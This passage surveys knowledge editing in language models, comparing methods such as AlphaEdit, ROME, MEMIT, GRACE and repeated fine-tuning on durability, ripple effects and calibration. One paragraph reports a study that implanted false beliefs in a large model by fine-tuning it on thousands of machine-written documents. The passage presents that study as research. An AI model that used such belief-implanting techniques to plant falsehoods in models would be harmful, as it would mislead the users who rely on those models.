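An edited model can give the new answer and still choose the old one when both are options. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited 1,000 facts in Llama 3 8B, then gave the model multiple-choice questions that included the old and new answers (*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*).

| Editing method | Wrote the new answer | Chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 34% |
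| AlphaEdit | 78% | 79% |
| RLEdit | 73% | 42% |
| UltraEdit | 59% | 37% |

RLEdit and UltraEdit, two more recent methods, mostly taught the model to write the new answer without making it much more likely to choose that answer. AlphaEdit did much better, but when the prompt included a passage supporting the old answer, how often the model chose the new one fell from 79% to 6%. An edited model that retrieves an outdated page may therefore return to its original error. Xie, Cao and colleagues likewise found in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* that models with near-perfect scores on the usual tests remained prone to giving the old answer.

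Changing a fact should also change whatever follows from it. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also say that the tower is in France. Researchers call these consequences *ripple effects*, and *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) reports a large gap between success on edited facts and on related ones. ROME can fail even when a sentence is only reversed. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

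In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested more distant consequences. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, including that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then gave the model tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model it had been trained on something false, and had another model argue with it for four turns.

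AlphaEdit often changed one aspect of a claim without changing the rest. A persuasive prompt affected how the model reasoned about the claim's consequences, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. The most effective method was fine-tuning on 40,000 machine-written documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true. The resulting beliefs affected related tasks and usually survived challenges, unless they contradicted basic science or history. A true correction should be easier to defend than these false claims were, since it fits the rest of what the model knows. But thorough training can also make a model defend a falsehood, so a mistaken correction could do more harm than a superficial one.

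### Damage from repeated edits

The small disturbances to other keys add up. When Yang, Sun and colleagues made 1,000 corrections one after another, models edited with ROME answered about 0.1% of the corrected questions correctly and kept at most 3% of their answers to unrelated questions. MEMIT worked best when it wrote all 1,000 facts at once, but its success rate was still below 30%.

The usual tests of an edit can miss even severe damage to the model. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits with five combinations of model and method. Three of the edited models fell to chance level on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, while the usual tests still showed that every edit had succeeded.

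Developers may also need to change a fact more than once, because the world has changed or the first correction was wrong. Gu and colleagues edited their 1,000 facts to the right answers, then to false ones, then back to the right ones. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the right answer 79% of the time after the first round and 57% after the third. Developers can undo a bad edit completely by restoring a saved copy of the weights, but this also removes any other edits made since that copy was saved.

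### Fine-tuning, prompts and external memories

Fine-tuning looked like a poor alternative in early tests, partly because researchers trained on one fact until the model had learned it and then moved on, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, instead went through the whole list repeatedly, as in ordinary training. With 1,000 facts, this change alone raised one method's success on Llama 3 8B from 75% to 99.7%, and another's from 4% to 91%.

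They then developed their own version, which updates a small group of facts at a time and changes only one part of the model. These are the results after 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, with the models answering freely. General ability is the average score on five tests, which was 57 for the unedited model.

| Method | Original wording | Rewordings | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26% | 23% | 26 |
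| AlphaEdit | 65% | 41% | 55 |
| New fine-tuning method | 99% | 76% | 57 |

The method also wrote 100,000 facts into a 72-billion-parameter model with 99.8% success, but only 58% of the edits still worked when the prompt was reworded. The model's general ability fell by about two points. Developers can add a correction later by retraining on the accumulated list, which takes far less computation than training a new model. Yang, Tang and colleagues did not test whether the model's answers about the consequences of each fact also changed.

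Their results also weaken the case for locating a fact before editing it. Fine-tuning almost any part of any layer could make the model give the new answers, so a successful edit in one place is not good evidence that the model had stored the old fact there.

Developers can store a correction and add it to the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. According to *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge* (2024), this mainly raises the new answer's score and leaves the old answer's score about the same or somewhat lower. If the old answer has a score of 5, the new one has a score of 2, and there are no other answers, the old answer has a probability of 95%. Raising the new answer's score to 6 lowers that probability to 27%, but it returns to 95% once the correction is no longer in the prompt. The system therefore has to retrieve the correction every time it is relevant, but developers can read,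 change or delete it without affecting other facts.

Some external memories instead store new values beside a layer and use them when the layer's current activity resembles a stored key. GRACE, one such system, preserved all the unrelated answers in the test of 1,000 corrections, but gave the corrected answer only about 2% of the time. Part of the problem was recognising when to use the stored value. Adding ordinary task instructions to the prompt cut GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41%, even in a test that supplied the correct earlier tokens.

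### Does an edit change confidence?

An edit can replace a confident error with a correct answer that the model is less sure of. After a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability was 98 percentage points higher than the old one's when the prompt used the original wording, but only 63 points higher when the prompt was reworded.

In *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) compared ten models' answer probabilities with their accuracy. On reworded questions, both ROME and a correction in the prompt usually raised accuracy more than they raised the probability of the answer. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that this happens because an edit counts as successful as soon as the new answer is more probable than any other. If the new answers to 100 questions each have a probability of 60%, the model can get all 100 right while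 being only 60% confident. Chat models tend to be overconfident before editing, so the two biases partly cancelled out.

This shift towards caution applies to the edited facts, so an edit to Kalai's birthday would not teach a model to doubt the other birthdays it invents. Many edits can also make the model's confidence less useful on facts nobody edited. Anand tested a model on 174 unedited facts it knew, showing it passages that agreed or disagreed with its answers. After 1,000 edits to other facts, the error rate among the quarter of its decisions about these passages that it was most confident in rose from 22% to 34%. A cautious form of fine-tuning, applied one fact at a time, made the model much worse at ranking these decisions by confidence, while random weight changes of the same size had almost no effect on the ranking. The fine-tuning left the model's MMLU score unchanged, so a developer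 who checked only MMLU would see no harm. Measuring accuracy over all the decisions about passages would show only about a third as much harm as measuring it over the most confident ones, which users are most likely to trust.
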